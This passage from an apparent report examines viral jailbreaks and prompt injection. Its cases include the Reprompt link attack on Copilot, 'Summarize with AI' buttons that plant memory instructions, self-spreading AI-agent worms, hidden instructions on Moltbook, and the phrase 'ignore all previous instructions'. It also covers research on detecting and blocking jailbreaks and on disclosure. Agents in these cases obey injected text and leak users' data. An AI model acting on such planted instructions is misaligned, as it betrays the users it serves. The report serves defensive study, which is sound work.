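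The attack succeeded nearly 80% of the time in Fu and colleagues' full tests. It worked on Le Chat, from the French company Mistral, and on the Chinese chatbot ChatGLM. Mistral changed its product after the researchers reported the problem. The researchers ran the attack themselves, so nobody's data was stolen. They showed what a chatbot might do with such a prompt, but did not measure how many people would agree to paste a block of gibberish into it.

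### Links and buttons that enter the prompt for you

An attacker doesn't have to persuade anyone to paste a prompt, because some chatbots accept links that open a new chat with the prompt already in it. These links are useful for sharing prompts, but they can also be used in attacks. In January 2026 the security company Varonis described one such attack on Microsoft's Copilot, which it named Reprompt.

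Security researchers at Varonis demonstrated an attack on the personal version of Copilot that began when a user clicked a link to the genuine Copilot website. Copilot ran the prompt in the link without waiting for approval, and could send the attacker personal information from the user's account and earlier chats. The attack could continue after the user had closed the chat. Microsoft had fixed the flaw by the time Varonis published, and there were no documented victims.

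Checking the web address, the usual advice about suspicious links, would have helped little because the address really did belong to Microsoft. The person who clicked technically ran the prompt, but had neither typed nor read it.

Companies were already using a milder version of the same trick. In February 2026 Microsoft's security researchers reported on website buttons with labels such as "Summarize with AI". Clicking one opened an AI assistant with a prompt already entered. The prompt contained a request for the summary, but also an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future. Over about two months, Microsoft found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries.

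These were ordinary businesses trying to promote themselves, and they used ready-made tools to create the buttons. The visitor got the promised summary and had little reason to suspect that the button did anything else. If the instruction stayed in the assistant's memory, it could affect advice weeks later about which product to buy or which doctor to trust. Greshake and colleagues had warned in 2023 that an injection could persist from one session to the next if the model copied it into memory.

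Microsoft's report is much stronger evidence of real use than a laboratory demonstration, because the companies had put the prompts where the public could run them. It is weaker evidence of harm, because Microsoft counted prompts and companies but did not identify people who had followed bad advice as a result. Some assistants may have ignored the extra instruction, and some of the companies may have deserved the recommendation.

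### Agents that read shared prompts for their owners

An AI agent carries out tasks, such as answering email or using websites, with little supervision. It can encounter a malicious prompt and act on it while its owner is doing something else. Greshake and colleagues saw that such a prompt could spread like a computer worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to the next. An email assistant might read a message containing the prompt, obey it, and send the prompt on to other people.

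*Here Comes The AI Worm* describes a message that Cohen, Bitton and Nassi built in 2024, which made an AI email assistant leak personal data and pass the message on to other assistants. They kept the worm inside their own test system, where it proved that a prompt could spread by itself.

Two years later, in late January 2026, a website called Moltbook opened where agents could read prompts from strangers. It looked like Reddit but was meant for AI agents, and people were supposed only to watch. An owner signed up an agent by sending it a link to a page of instructions, which also told it to return regularly. The agent could then read other members' posts, and perhaps act on them, without showing them to its owner.

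Researchers at Simula Research Laboratory in Norway found hidden instructions aimed at other agents in 506 of those posts, or 2.6% of the content they sampled. People, or their agents, were therefore trying to inject prompts on a public site, but the count doesn't show how often they succeeded, because an agent can read a malicious post and ignore it.

The best-documented harm on Moltbook came from a badly configured database, not from a prompt. The security company Wiz found that the database exposed about 1.5 million login tokens and some 35,000 email addresses, leaving real people's private data open to strangers.

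The same mistake could have made a prompt attack much worse. Wiz found that outsiders could edit existing posts, so an attacker could have put malicious instructions into a popular one and waited for agents to read it. Wiz did not report that anyone had done this, and Moltbook fixed the flaw within hours of hearing from Wiz.

Moltbook's size is also a poor guide to how far a prompt could have spread. Wiz found only about 17,000 owners behind the 1.5 million registered agents, an average of about 88 agents each. People could post while pretending to be agents, so some of the apparent spread of ideas between machines was probably people copying and pasting.

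Neither Simula nor Wiz documented a prompt that copied itself from agent to agent across the site. An owner whose agent picked one up might have had trouble noticing, since the text would have appeared in the agent's records and not in a chat the owner was reading.

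## Detecting and blocking a prompt while it spreads

Once a prompt is circulating, a developer can notice it, reproduce its effect, block the wording, extend the block to variants, retrain its filters, and tell users what happened. Researchers have tested the filtering steps in some detail, but they know much less about how soon developers notice a viral prompt or what they tell the people who ran it.

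### Noticing a prompt and reproducing its effect

A developer may learn of a prompt from a journalist, a security company or an upset user. It can also watch the forums where people share prompts, as Gasmi and colleagues do with the software behind PrompTrend. On Reddit, the software prioritises threads with many comments relative to their upvotes, because a busy discussion often follows a real discovery. It discards posts that score too low in a keyword search, then uses a language model to check whether the rest describe a weakness. The researchers say that concentrating on productive sources cut the data by 73% and still covered 94% of the significant discussions. However, the prompts they tested included none from X, where the photo-restoration prompt spread.

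The developer's own logs are probably a better place to look. When a prompt goes viral, the same passage appears in them from many unrelated accounts within a few days, which doesn't happen with a private jailbreak. But the harmless prompts for roasts and 1980s photos would show the same pattern, so the developer also needs to find out what a repeated prompt does.

*JailbreaksOverTime*, a study led from the University of California, Berkeley, tests an automated way to do this, called active monitoring. The system starts with replies that a moderation tool has flagged as harmful. A language model separates the user's prompt into the reusable jailbreak and the question attached to it. The system then replaces the question with ten others in turn, each asking for a different kind of harmful material, and sends the new prompts to a small model. If the replies contain at least five kinds of harm,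 the system labels the original prompt a jailbreak. Requiring several kinds of harm helps exclude long prompts written for a single purpose, which tend to produce the same material whatever the question.

Active monitoring caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced a harmful reply, while wrongly flagging 1% of ordinary prompts. It also caught 51% of one type of machine-generated attack and 79% of another, counting only attacks that produced harmful replies. Neither type was in the study's data. A detector trained on earlier jailbreaks caught 10% and 14%.

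Like the tools used on WildChat, active monitoring misses a jailbreak attached to a harmless question. The researchers argue that if a jailbreak works and becomes popular, somebody will soon use it for something harmful, and the system will catch it then. That is plausible for a general-purpose jailbreak such as DAN, but the argument wouldn't apply to the photo-restoration prompt, which had no separate question that a user could replace with a harmful one.

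If a prompt produces a forbidden picture once in every 100 tries, a developer needs about 300 tries for a 95% chance of reproducing it at least once. The developer also has to recreate the original conditions, which may include the user's stored memories, the model's mode or, in the restoration case, a missing attachment. The text of the prompt alone may therefore not be enough to reproduce the problem.

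### Blocking the wording and its variants

The quickest response is a rule that blocks the prompt's text. This stops exact copies, but people reword prompts all the time, and a slight variation got past OpenAI's fix for the restoration prompt in June 2026.

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a filter could learn to block a whole family of jailbreaks from very few examples. The researchers used six attack methods from the research literature, including one that hid the request in a cipher and another that led up to it over several messages. They assumed that the developer could identify a successful attack only after the user had received the answer, so their method can't protect the first people to run a prompt.

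For each attack method, researchers started with a small number of successful examples. A language model then wrote 1,000 imitations, each using the same trick to ask for something harmful. The researchers call this step "proliferation". They used the imitations and ordinary prompts from WildChat to build five defences, which they tested with GPT-4o and two smaller open models.

The best defence retrained a filter that checked requests before the model answered them. After one example of each attack method, the attacks' success rate fell by 99.6% on new attacks of the same kind and by 93.6% on altered versions that the filter had not seen. For the cipher attack, the altered version used a different code. These reductions are relative, so an attack that had worked half the time would succeed about 0.2% of the time after the first reduction and about 3.2% after the second.

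Another defence used a language model to write text-matching rules, which is close to what a developer does when blocking a prompt's wording. With one example per attack method, these rules cut the success rate of the original attacks more than fifteenfold, but they lost much more of their effect on altered versions than the retrained filter did. Without the imitations, attacks on the retrained filter succeeded about 12% of the time on average across the original and altered versions, compared with about 1.3% with the full set.

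All five defences refused more harmless requests than before. Peng and colleagues call the increase "minimal" for the retrained filter, but they show it only in a chart, without giving a number. Their measurement may also understate the increase, because they trained the filter on harmless WildChat prompts and then measured refusals on the same collection. They acknowledge that part of the good result may come from the filter adapting to WildChat.

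The attacks also differed from most viral prompts because the researchers generated them with software and aimed every one at a harmful request. People on Reddit might change a prompt in ways that the imitations don't cover. Still, if one example is enough to block most variants of an attack, the developer benefits greatly from hearing about a prompt early.

### How quickly a detector goes out of date

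A filter trained on this month's jailbreaks may miss next month's. To measure this, *JailbreaksOverTime* puts 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 ordinary prompts in date order, from February to December 2023. The ordinary prompts came from WildChat. Some of the jailbreaks came from Shen and colleagues' collection. The researchers relabelled the prompts they took from it and dropped roughly two-thirds, mostly because they weren't general-purpose jailbreaks, which left about 900.

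The other 3,000 came from a simulation of people choosing prompts on Jailbreak Chat. The researchers recovered vote counts from 188 archived copies of the site and modeled two kinds of visitor. Novices want something that works and are most likely to come across well-known prompts, so their chance of picking a prompt is proportional to its total votes. Experienced users follow the latest trends, so their chance is proportional to how fast that total is growing.

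Suppose the site lists only two prompts. The older one has 900 votes and is gaining one a day, while the newer one has 100 and is gaining nine a day. A simulated novice picks the older prompt 90% of the time, and a simulated experienced user picks the newer one 90% of the time. The researchers drew ten prompts for each day, and each draw was equally likely to follow the novice's rule or the experienced user's.

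These rules are assumptions about how people choose. In WildChat, the famous DAN prompt had far more users than jailbreaks that seemed to work better, which gives the novice rule some support. But neither rule describes people who run an adversarial prompt unknowingly, because both kinds of simulated visitor are looking for a jailbreak. The researchers also attached a harmful question to every prompt that lacked one.

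They trained a detector on the first month of data, using labels that people had checked. One version never changed after that. Another labelled the new prompts each week, added them to its training data as if its labels were correct, and retrained. A third retrained each week with the true labels, which would be far too expensive in practice because people would have to check every prompt.

| Detector | Jailbreaks missed, with 1% of ordinary prompts wrongly flagged | Jailbreaks missed, with 0.1% wrongly flagged |
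|---|---|---|
| Never retrained | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Retrained weekly on true labels | 0.2% | 0.3% |

The unchanged detector got steadily worse, and by the last month it was missing 5.5% of jailbreaks at the stricter setting, compared with 0.3% for the self-trained detector. The researchers attribute the self-trained detector's success to the fact that general-purpose jailbreaks changed slowly, so each week's detector could correctly label nearly all of the next week's prompts.

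Self-training depends on starting with enough checked labels. When the researchers started with one week of them instead of a month, the self-trained detector missed 2.5% of jailbreaks at the 1% setting. That was slightly worse than leaving the detector alone, presumably because it was training on its own labeling errors.

The detector would probably perform worse against a new viral prompt than it did in this test. The 3,000 simulated choices came from only 76 jailbreaks, so each jailbreak appeared about 39 times on average, with a different question attached. After the first few appearances, the detector had often seen almost the same text before. The researchers also ignored each prompt's history before the day it received the most votes, so the test leaves out the early part of its spread, when a block would do the most good. They also assumed attackers would not adapt their prompts to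 the detector.

### How popularity helps and hurts the defender

Repetition also makes a jailbreak easier to detect in real traffic. A single use may pass unnoticed, but the developer has 10,000 chances to find a prompt that 10,000 people paste. Peng and colleagues point out that a quick response is more useful if people try a jailbreak on something minor, such as making the model swear, before anyone uses it for something dangerous. A viral joke could therefore give the developer time to fix the weakness before a more serious attacker takes an interest.

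Defenders also have less time when a prompt is popular, because members of a large forum can produce variants faster than a company can test a new filter. If a prompt does serious harm on its first use, the company can't respond in time to prevent it. Peng and colleagues therefore think rapid response suits problems where each failure does limited damage.

Blocking also affects harmless users. At its best setting, the self-trained detector wrongly flags 0.1% of ordinary prompts, and almost all prompts are ordinary. Suppose a chatbot receives a million prompts and 1,000 of them are jailbreaks. The detector would catch about 997 of the jailbreaks and also flag about 999 ordinary prompts, so about half of the people it blocked would have sent an ordinary prompt. This problem is easy to overlook in the study's own data, where about one prompt in six was a jailbreak.

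Even that calculation leaves out people who run a real jailbreak for a harmless reason. Flagging someone who pasted DAN and asked for a football prediction would count as a correct detection, because the detector looks for jailbreaks, not harm. WildChat's ordinary prompts don't show how often this happens either, because the researchers searched them for jailbreaks and relabelled the 54 they found.

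### Filters that don't wait for the prompt

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are filters designed to block jailbreaks that no one has seen before. The company writes a "constitution", a list of rules about what is allowed and what isn't, and trains the filters on AI-generated examples based on those rules. It published the first version in January 2025 and improved on it a year later in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. The versions in that paper cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so they would not have blocked SupremacyAGI or the restored photos.

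The newest system in the paper works in two stages. While the model writes an answer, a linear probe, which takes very little compute, checks the model's internal activity for signs of harmful content. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate AI classifier, and the system combines the two scores to decide whether to stop the answer. Because most conversations never reach the second stage, the system uses about a fortieth as much compute as the single exchange classifier the researchers built earlier.

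Anthropic paid outsiders to attack each system. They had to find a single method that would get detailed answers to eight dangerous questions, and the researchers counted a "high-risk vulnerability" when a method worked on more than five of them.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
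| Two-stage classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Two-stage with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The newest system did best, but attackers found only one vulnerability, which is too few for a precise comparison. At the previous generation's rate, they would have found about four in 198,000 attempts, so luck could explain part of the improvement. Nobody in the paid programme found a universal jailbreak that got the model to answer all eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The two-stage classifier had passed the same test, but experts outside the programme later broke it with automated tools and a lot of effort.

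The researchers contrast the newest system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for its original classifiers in 2025. But the previous-generation system in their own comparison refused only 0.073% of requests, so the new design accounts for little of that fall. The newest system also refuses slightly more than the two before it, though its rate is still only one request in 2,000. That rate comes from a month in which the system assessed real conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the background, and it includes requests that deserved a refusal.

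Some of the jailbreaks that got past the previous generation of filters also made the model less capable. When the researchers tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions using two jailbreaks that broke up the request and disguised the answer, its score fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. Someone who copies such a prompt may get past the filter but receive a wrong answer, and not know enough to notice.

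### Retraining after a jailbreak in June 2026

The best public account of a company retraining a filter after a jailbreak concerns Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon found a way to make the model identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Although this jailbreak was a research finding, the technical response to a viral prompt would be much the same.

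Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reports that the classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though the company doesn't say how many more. Fable 5 already had an unusually large "safety margin": its filters deliberately blocked many requests that were probably harmless so that they would miss fewer dangerous ones.

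Anthropic says that the jailbreak was minor, that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. The company had an interest in this conclusion because the government had restricted its product over the report. It also says that government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and judged both extraordinarily strong. If the jailbreak was as minor as the company says, many programmers are now putting up with extra refusals for a small gain in safety.

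### What users find out

When Fable 5's filter blocks a request, the user sees a notice and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. This is good for someone who has copied a prompt without understanding it, because they learn that something in the text triggered a safeguard and still get help with whatever they wanted. OpenAI's unannounced block on known jailbreaks in late 2023 gave people only a refusal.

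The developer could use a more specific notice to tell users that the text they pasted matches a known jailbreak. This would help people who ran the prompt unknowingly the most, but it would also show a deliberate attacker what to change. The developer could reduce this risk by naming the viral prompt without saying which words the filter recognised. Naming a prompt that is already all over social media reveals very little.

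A notice that appears when a filter blocks a request can't reach people who ran the prompt before the filter existed. They may have received a disturbing picture, or stored instructions in the chatbot's memory that will affect later answers. The developer could find many of them by searching its logs for the prompt and then send them a short explanation. But this would mean searching private conversations for a purpose users may not expect.

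### What social platforms can do

Social platforms can slow a prompt's spread by removing posts, closing forums or recommending a trend to fewer people. Closing a forum is the least selective of these methods, and Reddit used it when it banned r/ChatGPTJailbreak. A ban like this probably reduces the number of people who stumble on a jailbreak, but it does less to stop committed users, who can move to Discord or private groups.

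It also makes a developer's job harder, because a company can't easily watch a private group. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of whether Reddit's ban reduced the use of jailbreaks or just moved it elsewhere.

Moderators would also struggle to recognise many harmful prompts. Posts labelled as jailbreaks are easy to find, but the photo-restoration prompt looked like an ordinary request, and a platform couldn't reasonably remove every post about restoring photos. Moderators would have to run the prompt themselves, perhaps hundreds of times, or rely on a warning from the developer. If the developer issued a warning, the platform could add a note to popular posts explaining what the prompt may produce, so that people could decide whether to run it.

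Unusually, the same company runs both X and the chatbot. During the undressing trend, the company could see the requests, the pictures and the spread of both without waiting for anyone to report them.

### Whether to publish, report or withhold a jailbreak

Someone who finds a jailbreak can publish it, tell the developer first, or keep it private. In software security, the long-standing custom is usually to report a flaw privately, then publish it once the company has had time to fix it. Longpre and colleagues argue in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) that AI flaw reporting lags far behind. They propose standard reports that make a flaw easier to reproduce, disclosure programmes that accept many kinds of flaw and protect researchers from legal action, and a shared system for passing reports to every company affected.

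The shared system matters because a jailbreak often works on several companies' models. Mindgard reported its altered restoration prompt to OpenAI in May 2026 but didn't contact Grok's maker until June. With a shared system, both companies might have been testing it in May. Legal protection matters because a researcher has to break a company's rules to confirm that a jailbreak works. Anthropic now accepts reports of Fable 5 jailbreaks through the security platform HackerOne, but that programme covers only cybersecurity, much narrower than what Longpre and colleagues propose.

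Publishing lets other researchers check whether a fix works, smaller developers test their own models, and users find out what a popular prompt does. Publicity can also pressure a company that sends only an automated reply to a private report, as Mindgard says Grok's maker did. In a post about Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic notes that the security community has long thought responsible disclosure helps defenders more than attackers.

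The argument for publishing details after a fix is weaker for jailbreaks than for ordinary software. A software update can often remove a fault completely, so publishing the details afterwards mainly endangers people who haven't installed it. A jailbreak fix is usually partial, and a published prompt gives everyone a starting point for the next variant. People with no technical skill can also use a jailbreak by pasting it, while many software faults take an expert to exploit.

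The results from Peng and colleagues support telling the developer first. Their filter needed only one example of an attack to block most of its variants, and a private report can supply that example. A deadline for publication would keep pressure on a slow company, and whoever found the attack could publish the results and describe the general weakness without including a working prompt. Once a prompt has gone viral, keeping its text secret achieves little, but a finder can still withhold a change that makes it worse.

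Anthropic's draft scale for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks gives finders another reason to report privately. It scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily someone can obtain it. A technique that is already public gets the maximum score on the last criterion, while one that took months of specialist work or that a trusted reporter has kept confidential gets zero. Publishing a jailbreak can therefore raise its severity rating. However, a jailbreak that adds nothing to an attacker's existing tools gets the lowest rating no matter how many people copy it.

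The events of June 2026 gave finders a reason to stay silent. On 12 June, after learning of Amazon's report, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and to Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. According to Masnick (2026), in *fable 5*, Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, had alerted the government. Miller (2026) reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after a review.

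In July, Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous jailbreaker known for publishing jailbreaks, claimed to have a universal one but withheld it, citing a fear of "model bans". The phrase most likely refers to the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which had ended weeks earlier and which The Decoder also called a ban. Withholding the prompt kept it from people who would have copied it without understanding it, but it also prevented outsiders from checking whether the jailbreak was universal.

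Private reporting doesn't fully answer Pliny's worry, because the June controls followed a report from researchers, not a prompt spreading on social media. Anthropic has since promised to notify the government quickly about significant jailbreaks, so a finder who reports one privately can't assume only the company will hear about it. Anthropic hopes a common severity scale will help governments decide when a jailbreak is serious enough to act on. Until governments adopt one, a finder has to guess whether a report will lead to a better filter or to everyone losing access to the model.

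## Whether intent still separates adversarial from benign use

A filter can detect a copied jailbreak regardless of why someone ran it, but many definitions of a jailbreak depend on intent. *Don't Listen To Me* defines jailbreaking as manipulating prompts "with an intent to bypass" a model's constraints. Shen and colleagues describe jailbreak prompts as "deliberately crafted to bypass safeguards". These definitions work well when the same person writes and runs the prompt. When thousands of other people copy it, it is no longer clear whose intent the definitions refer to.

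### Whose intent counts

The author's intent stays the same however many people copy a prompt, but it doesn't show what those people intend. Whoever wrote "Do Anything Now" wanted ChatGPT to break its rules, while someone who pasted it later may not have. Microsoft's "exploit" label for SupremacyAGI doesn't show what each user intended either, and the photo-restoration prompt doesn't even have a known author.

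The runner's intent matters more when a company is deciding whether to ban someone. Unfortunately, it isn't in the text.

Another option is to judge intent by the purpose any reader would infer from the prompt. A page of instructions telling a chatbot that it has no rules has an obvious purpose, whoever pastes it, while a request to repair a photo has an innocent one. A filter can apply this test the first time it sees a prompt, but people can lie about their purpose. *Don't Listen To Me* (Yu et al.) has a category of jailbreaks called "disguised intent" for prompts that present a harmful request as research or a joke, but someone who really is doing research or joking might write the same prompt.

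Their definition of a jailbreak prompt partly solves this problem. It splits the input into *p*, the instructions meant to defeat the safeguard, and *q*, the question that follows. In a copied jailbreak, the author wrote *p*, but the person running it usually chose *q*. Pasting in DAN and asking about football is very different evidence of intent from pasting it in and asking for malware. This doesn't help with the restoration prompt, which has no separate question, or with a sexual role-play prompt that already specifies what the model should produce.

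Shen and colleagues found jailbreaks using labels that don't measure anyone's intent. They still call the accounts that shared the prompts "adversarial", though some people may have shared them only because they found them funny.

### Overriding a bot for a good reason

Even a person who clearly intends to bypass a model's instructions may mean no harm. People on social media use the phrase "ignore all previous instructions" to expose automated accounts. *Ignore All Previous Instructions* (Day, Jezierska and Woodgate, 2026) defends this practice as a form of peace building. Someone who suspects that a language model is writing an account's posts replies with the phrase and an absurd request, such as asking for a cupcake recipe. If the bot obeys, it drops its political script and publicly posts the recipe. A widely shared but unverified screenshot appears to show this happening to an account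 that had been spreading Russian propaganda about the war in Ukraine.

Day and colleagues call this jailbreaking, though it is closer to prompt injection because the bot acts on someone else's behalf. Either way, the user intends to override the operator's instructions, so a test based only on intent to bypass would classify this person as an attacker.

Day and colleagues defend the practice by arguing that it exposes manipulation without suppressing anyone's speech, and that it does little harm if the account belongs to a human, who will probably just be confused. The second claim seems a bit optimistic, because a human might play along and post a recipe, and would then look like a bot to everyone reading. They present no measurements of how often the trick works, and they acknowledge that a bot that resists it may seem more authentic than before.

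That problem is likely to grow. Learn Prompting's *The Viral Rise of Prompt Injection* describes OpenAI's "instruction hierarchy", a method that ranks the operator's instructions above the user's, and the user's above text from tools such as web search. A model that follows the hierarchy should ignore a stranger's demand for a recipe, so an account that doesn't produce one could still be a bot.

People also use the phrase for worse reasons. Day and colleagues mention research papers with hidden text telling AI reviewers to ignore their instructions and give only positive reviews. Learn Prompting describes a related case, in which customers got a Chevrolet dealership's chatbot to write code and, in one instance, to agree to sell a new car for $1. All these people knew they were overriding someone's instructions. A defender deciding how to treat them needs to know what they wanted from the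 bot and whom it would hurt.

When a jailbreak goes viral, asking whether a user wanted prohibited output is more useful than asking whether they meant to bypass a safeguard.

### How popularity dilutes the evidence

Suppose that a new jailbreak appears on a specialist forum and reaches TikTok two weeks later. The numbers in this table are invented.

| | Week one | Week three |
|---|---|---|
| People who run the prompt | 100 | 50,000 |
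| People who want prohibited output | 60 | 400 |
| Everyone else | 40 | 49,600 |
| Chance that a person who runs it wants prohibited output | 60% | 0.8% |

If a developer banned everyone who ran the prompt in week one, most of the bans would be justified. By week three, the same policy would ban 49,600 people who weren't seeking anything prohibited, along with 400 who were.

But the prompt hasn't become safer, because nearly seven times as many people now use it to seek prohibited output. A developer that tracked only the percentage of users doing so would wrongly conclude that the risk had fallen.

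Further evidence of intent helps, but it becomes less reliable as a prompt grows popular. Suppose half of the people who want prohibited output ask a follow-up question pressing for more of it, and 0.5% of everyone else does the same out of curiosity. The follow-up is then 100 times as common among people who want the output. In week one, about 30 of them would ask it, and hardly anyone else would. In week three, 200 of them would ask it, but so would 248 other people, so most people who asked it would not have wanted prohibited output.

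The arithmetic uses Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence. In week three, the odds that a runner wants prohibited output start at 400 to 49,600, or 1 to 124. Evidence that is 100 times as common among runners who want that output as among those who don't raises the odds to 100 to 124, a probability of about 45%. In week one, the odds start at 60 to 40, so the same evidence raises the probability above 99%.

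Real prompts may not follow this pattern. A prompt that spreads through a forum devoted to sexual deepfakes will keep attracting people who want sexual deepfakes. Users in the Grok trend could see what they were asking for, so the trend's popularity doesn't suggest that most of them were innocent. Dilution is most likely when a prompt spreads from people who know what it does to people who have only seen a funny screenshot.

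The real proportions for DAN are unknown, and WildChat's measure of success doesn't reveal them.

### What intent should decide

There is a good case for keeping intent as the test of adversarial use. A novelist and a poisoner might ask the same question about a toxin, and a company that ignores their purposes has to refuse both or answer both. Intent is also central to whether punishment is fair. Most people would think it wrong to ban someone for pasting in a joke that turned out to be a jailbreak, even if the text and output were the same as in a deliberate attack.

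A chatbot has to respond within seconds and learns a user's purpose mostly from what the user types. *Safety Not Found* reports that, in tests on teenagers' accounts, researchers got many more harmful replies by using pretexts such as homework or fiction. If a safeguard relies on stated intentions, people have a reason to claim acceptable ones, and once a successful excuse spreads, even someone with no skill can use it.

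A developer could instead ignore intent and judge only outputs and their effects. This works especially well for people who run a prompt unknowingly. Suppose the viral prompt produces a forbidden picture once in every 100 runs, whatever the user wants. If each of the 50,000 people in week three runs it once, it will produce about 500 forbidden pictures, and about 496 of them will go to people who weren't looking for one. A filter that blocked the finished pictures would protect those people without anyone having to infer their intent. It would also protect anyone pictured, whatever the user intended.

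But the effect of an answer can depend on who reads it. Information about the dangerous dose of a medicine may help a nurse and endanger a suicidal teenager. A rule based only on the text has to treat both readers alike. Applying a rule based on effects requires knowing something about the reader, which brings back much of the problem the rule was supposed to avoid.

Judging only outputs also does little to stop someone who keeps retrying a prompt that rarely works, because output filters treat each attempt separately and one may eventually get through. To prevent this, the company has to act against the account, which requires a way to distinguish persistence from bad luck.

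The most convincing approach is to base safeguards on effects and sanctions on intent. A mistaken refusal usually delays someone by a minute or two, although it can be much worse when the person urgently needs the answer. A mistaken ban can wipe out years of saved conversations, and a mistaken report to the police can do far more harm. Weak evidence can therefore be enough to block a picture but not to punish the person who asked for it. In the invented example, the developer would block prohibited output for all 50,000 people, ban nobody for a first run, and look more closely at those who kept trying to get it.

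The decision to block a prompt and the decision to punish its user can't always be separated. OpenAI already trains its Astra model to refuse more cybersecurity requests from accounts it considers higher risk, so its judgment of a user affects what it blocks. A security professional may need fewer refusals after proving who they are. And a sign that someone intends to hurt themselves is a reason to help them, not punish them. Still, these exceptions mostly concern a small number of risky subjects. For a prompt that thousands of people have copied as a joke, separating the two decisions avoids the most common injustice.

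### Better evidence and its privacy cost

A developer can learn more about a user's intent by looking beyond the copied prompt. If the prompt is a general-purpose jailbreak, the developer could start with the question the user attached to it. It could then check whether the user asked for more detail, reworded the prompt after a refusal, or came back to it over several days.

Each of these signs has an innocent explanation. People rephrase questions after mistaken refusals, as some of Grosse and Ebert's survey respondents did, and they rerun prompts that produced dull output. The best sign of adversarial intent is probably running the prompt again after it has produced prohibited output, though the person may be showing a friend or making a recording to report the problem.

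Someone or something has to read more of the user's conversations to gather this evidence. In the invented example, spending five minutes on each of the 50,000 people in week three would take a reviewer more than 4,000 hours, and 99.2% of those people would have wanted nothing prohibited. Reviewing only the 448 people who asked the follow-up question would take about 37 hours, but it would miss 200 people who wanted prohibited output and didn't ask for more. That trade-off is clearly acceptable for a prompt that produces rude jokes, but a company might reasonably reject it for one that gives useful help with a biological weapon.

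Automated review would reduce the number of strangers reading private chats, but the developer would still search a person's history because they joined a trend. The developer could limit the intrusion by examining only the conversation that contains the prompt, at least until it finds a second sign of serious intent. It could also delete the review's results for people it clears.

Lawsuits are giving companies reasons to examine users' intent more closely. Michigan Public (2026) reports on seven suits over a February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The suits accuse OpenAI of failing to tell the authorities about the shooter, whose account had been flagged for "gun violence activity and planning". In a suit over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the shooter planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT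 Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

These allegations concern signs of real violence, which are much more serious than a copied jailbreak. But if courts make companies responsible for every warning sign they notice, companies may report people on weaker evidence, including someone who pastes in a violent role-play prompt as a joke. Or they may avoid looking for warning signs, which would leave people in real danger worse off.

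### What the companies forbid

AI companies' rules don't treat intent in the same way. Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 prohibited users from intentionally bypassing its guardrails to get harmful output without the company's permission. Because the rule required both intent and a harmful aim, someone who used DAN to get a football prediction would have a good argument that they hadn't broken it, and someone who ran the prompt unknowingly would have an even better one.

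The terms of use that OpenAI relied on in court in 2025 prohibited bypassing its protective measures or safety mitigations. The rule didn't require a harmful aim, though the word "bypass" may suggest a deliberate act. Google's December 2024 policy on prohibited uses of generative AI barred circumventing safety filters, for example by manipulating a model into breaking Google's policies. It also allowed for exceptions on educational, scientific, artistic and other grounds. Companies revise these documents often, so later versions may differ.

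Anthropic's wording is the fairest to people who copy prompts but the hardest to enforce, because the company has to decide what a user was trying to do. A broader rule lets a company act quickly against a dangerous technique, but read literally, it could put tens of thousands of people in breach over a viral joke. Those users would then depend on the company choosing not to enforce its own terms.

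### Knowledge, recklessness and the innocent agent

Criminal law has finer categories than adversarial and benign. The Model Penal Code, a template that many American states have drawn on, distinguishes people who act purposely, knowingly, recklessly or negligently. Someone knowingly causes a result if they are aware that their conduct is practically certain to cause it. They act recklessly if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and negligently if they should have been aware of such a risk but weren't.

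Violating a chatbot's terms usually isn't a crime in itself, so these categories matter mainly when the output is illegal or someone uses it to commit an offence. They can still help a company decide how to treat a user. A person who pastes in the photo-restoration prompt after seeing only silly results is at most careless. Someone who has already received an illegal picture and runs the prompt again, without caring whether another appears, is much closer to recklessness.

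English law on indecent images of children makes a similar distinction. In *Smith and Jayson* (2002), the Court of Appeal held that "making" such an image requires a deliberate act by someone who knows that the image is, or is likely to be, an indecent image of a child. A person whose innocent request unexpectedly produced one would lack that knowledge when they entered the prompt. If they then kept the image, they could commit the separate offence of possession, which has only limited defences.

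The law also has a term, "innocent agent", for someone who is unknowingly used to commit a crime. In the 1840 English case *R v Michael*, a mother who wanted to kill her baby gave a nurse poison and said it was medicine. The nurse left it on a mantelpiece, where the nurse's young child found it and gave it to the baby. The court convicted the mother of murder, even though she hadn't chosen the child to deliver the poison and the child didn't know what it was.

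This resembles a prompt that passes from one unsuspecting person to another. Suppose an author writes a prompt that makes a runner's email assistant steal data from the runner's contacts, then promotes it as a tool for tidying an inbox. The runner starts the theft, but the author planned it and relied on the runner's ignorance. The author looks like the principal offender, and the runner is an innocent agent and possibly another victim.

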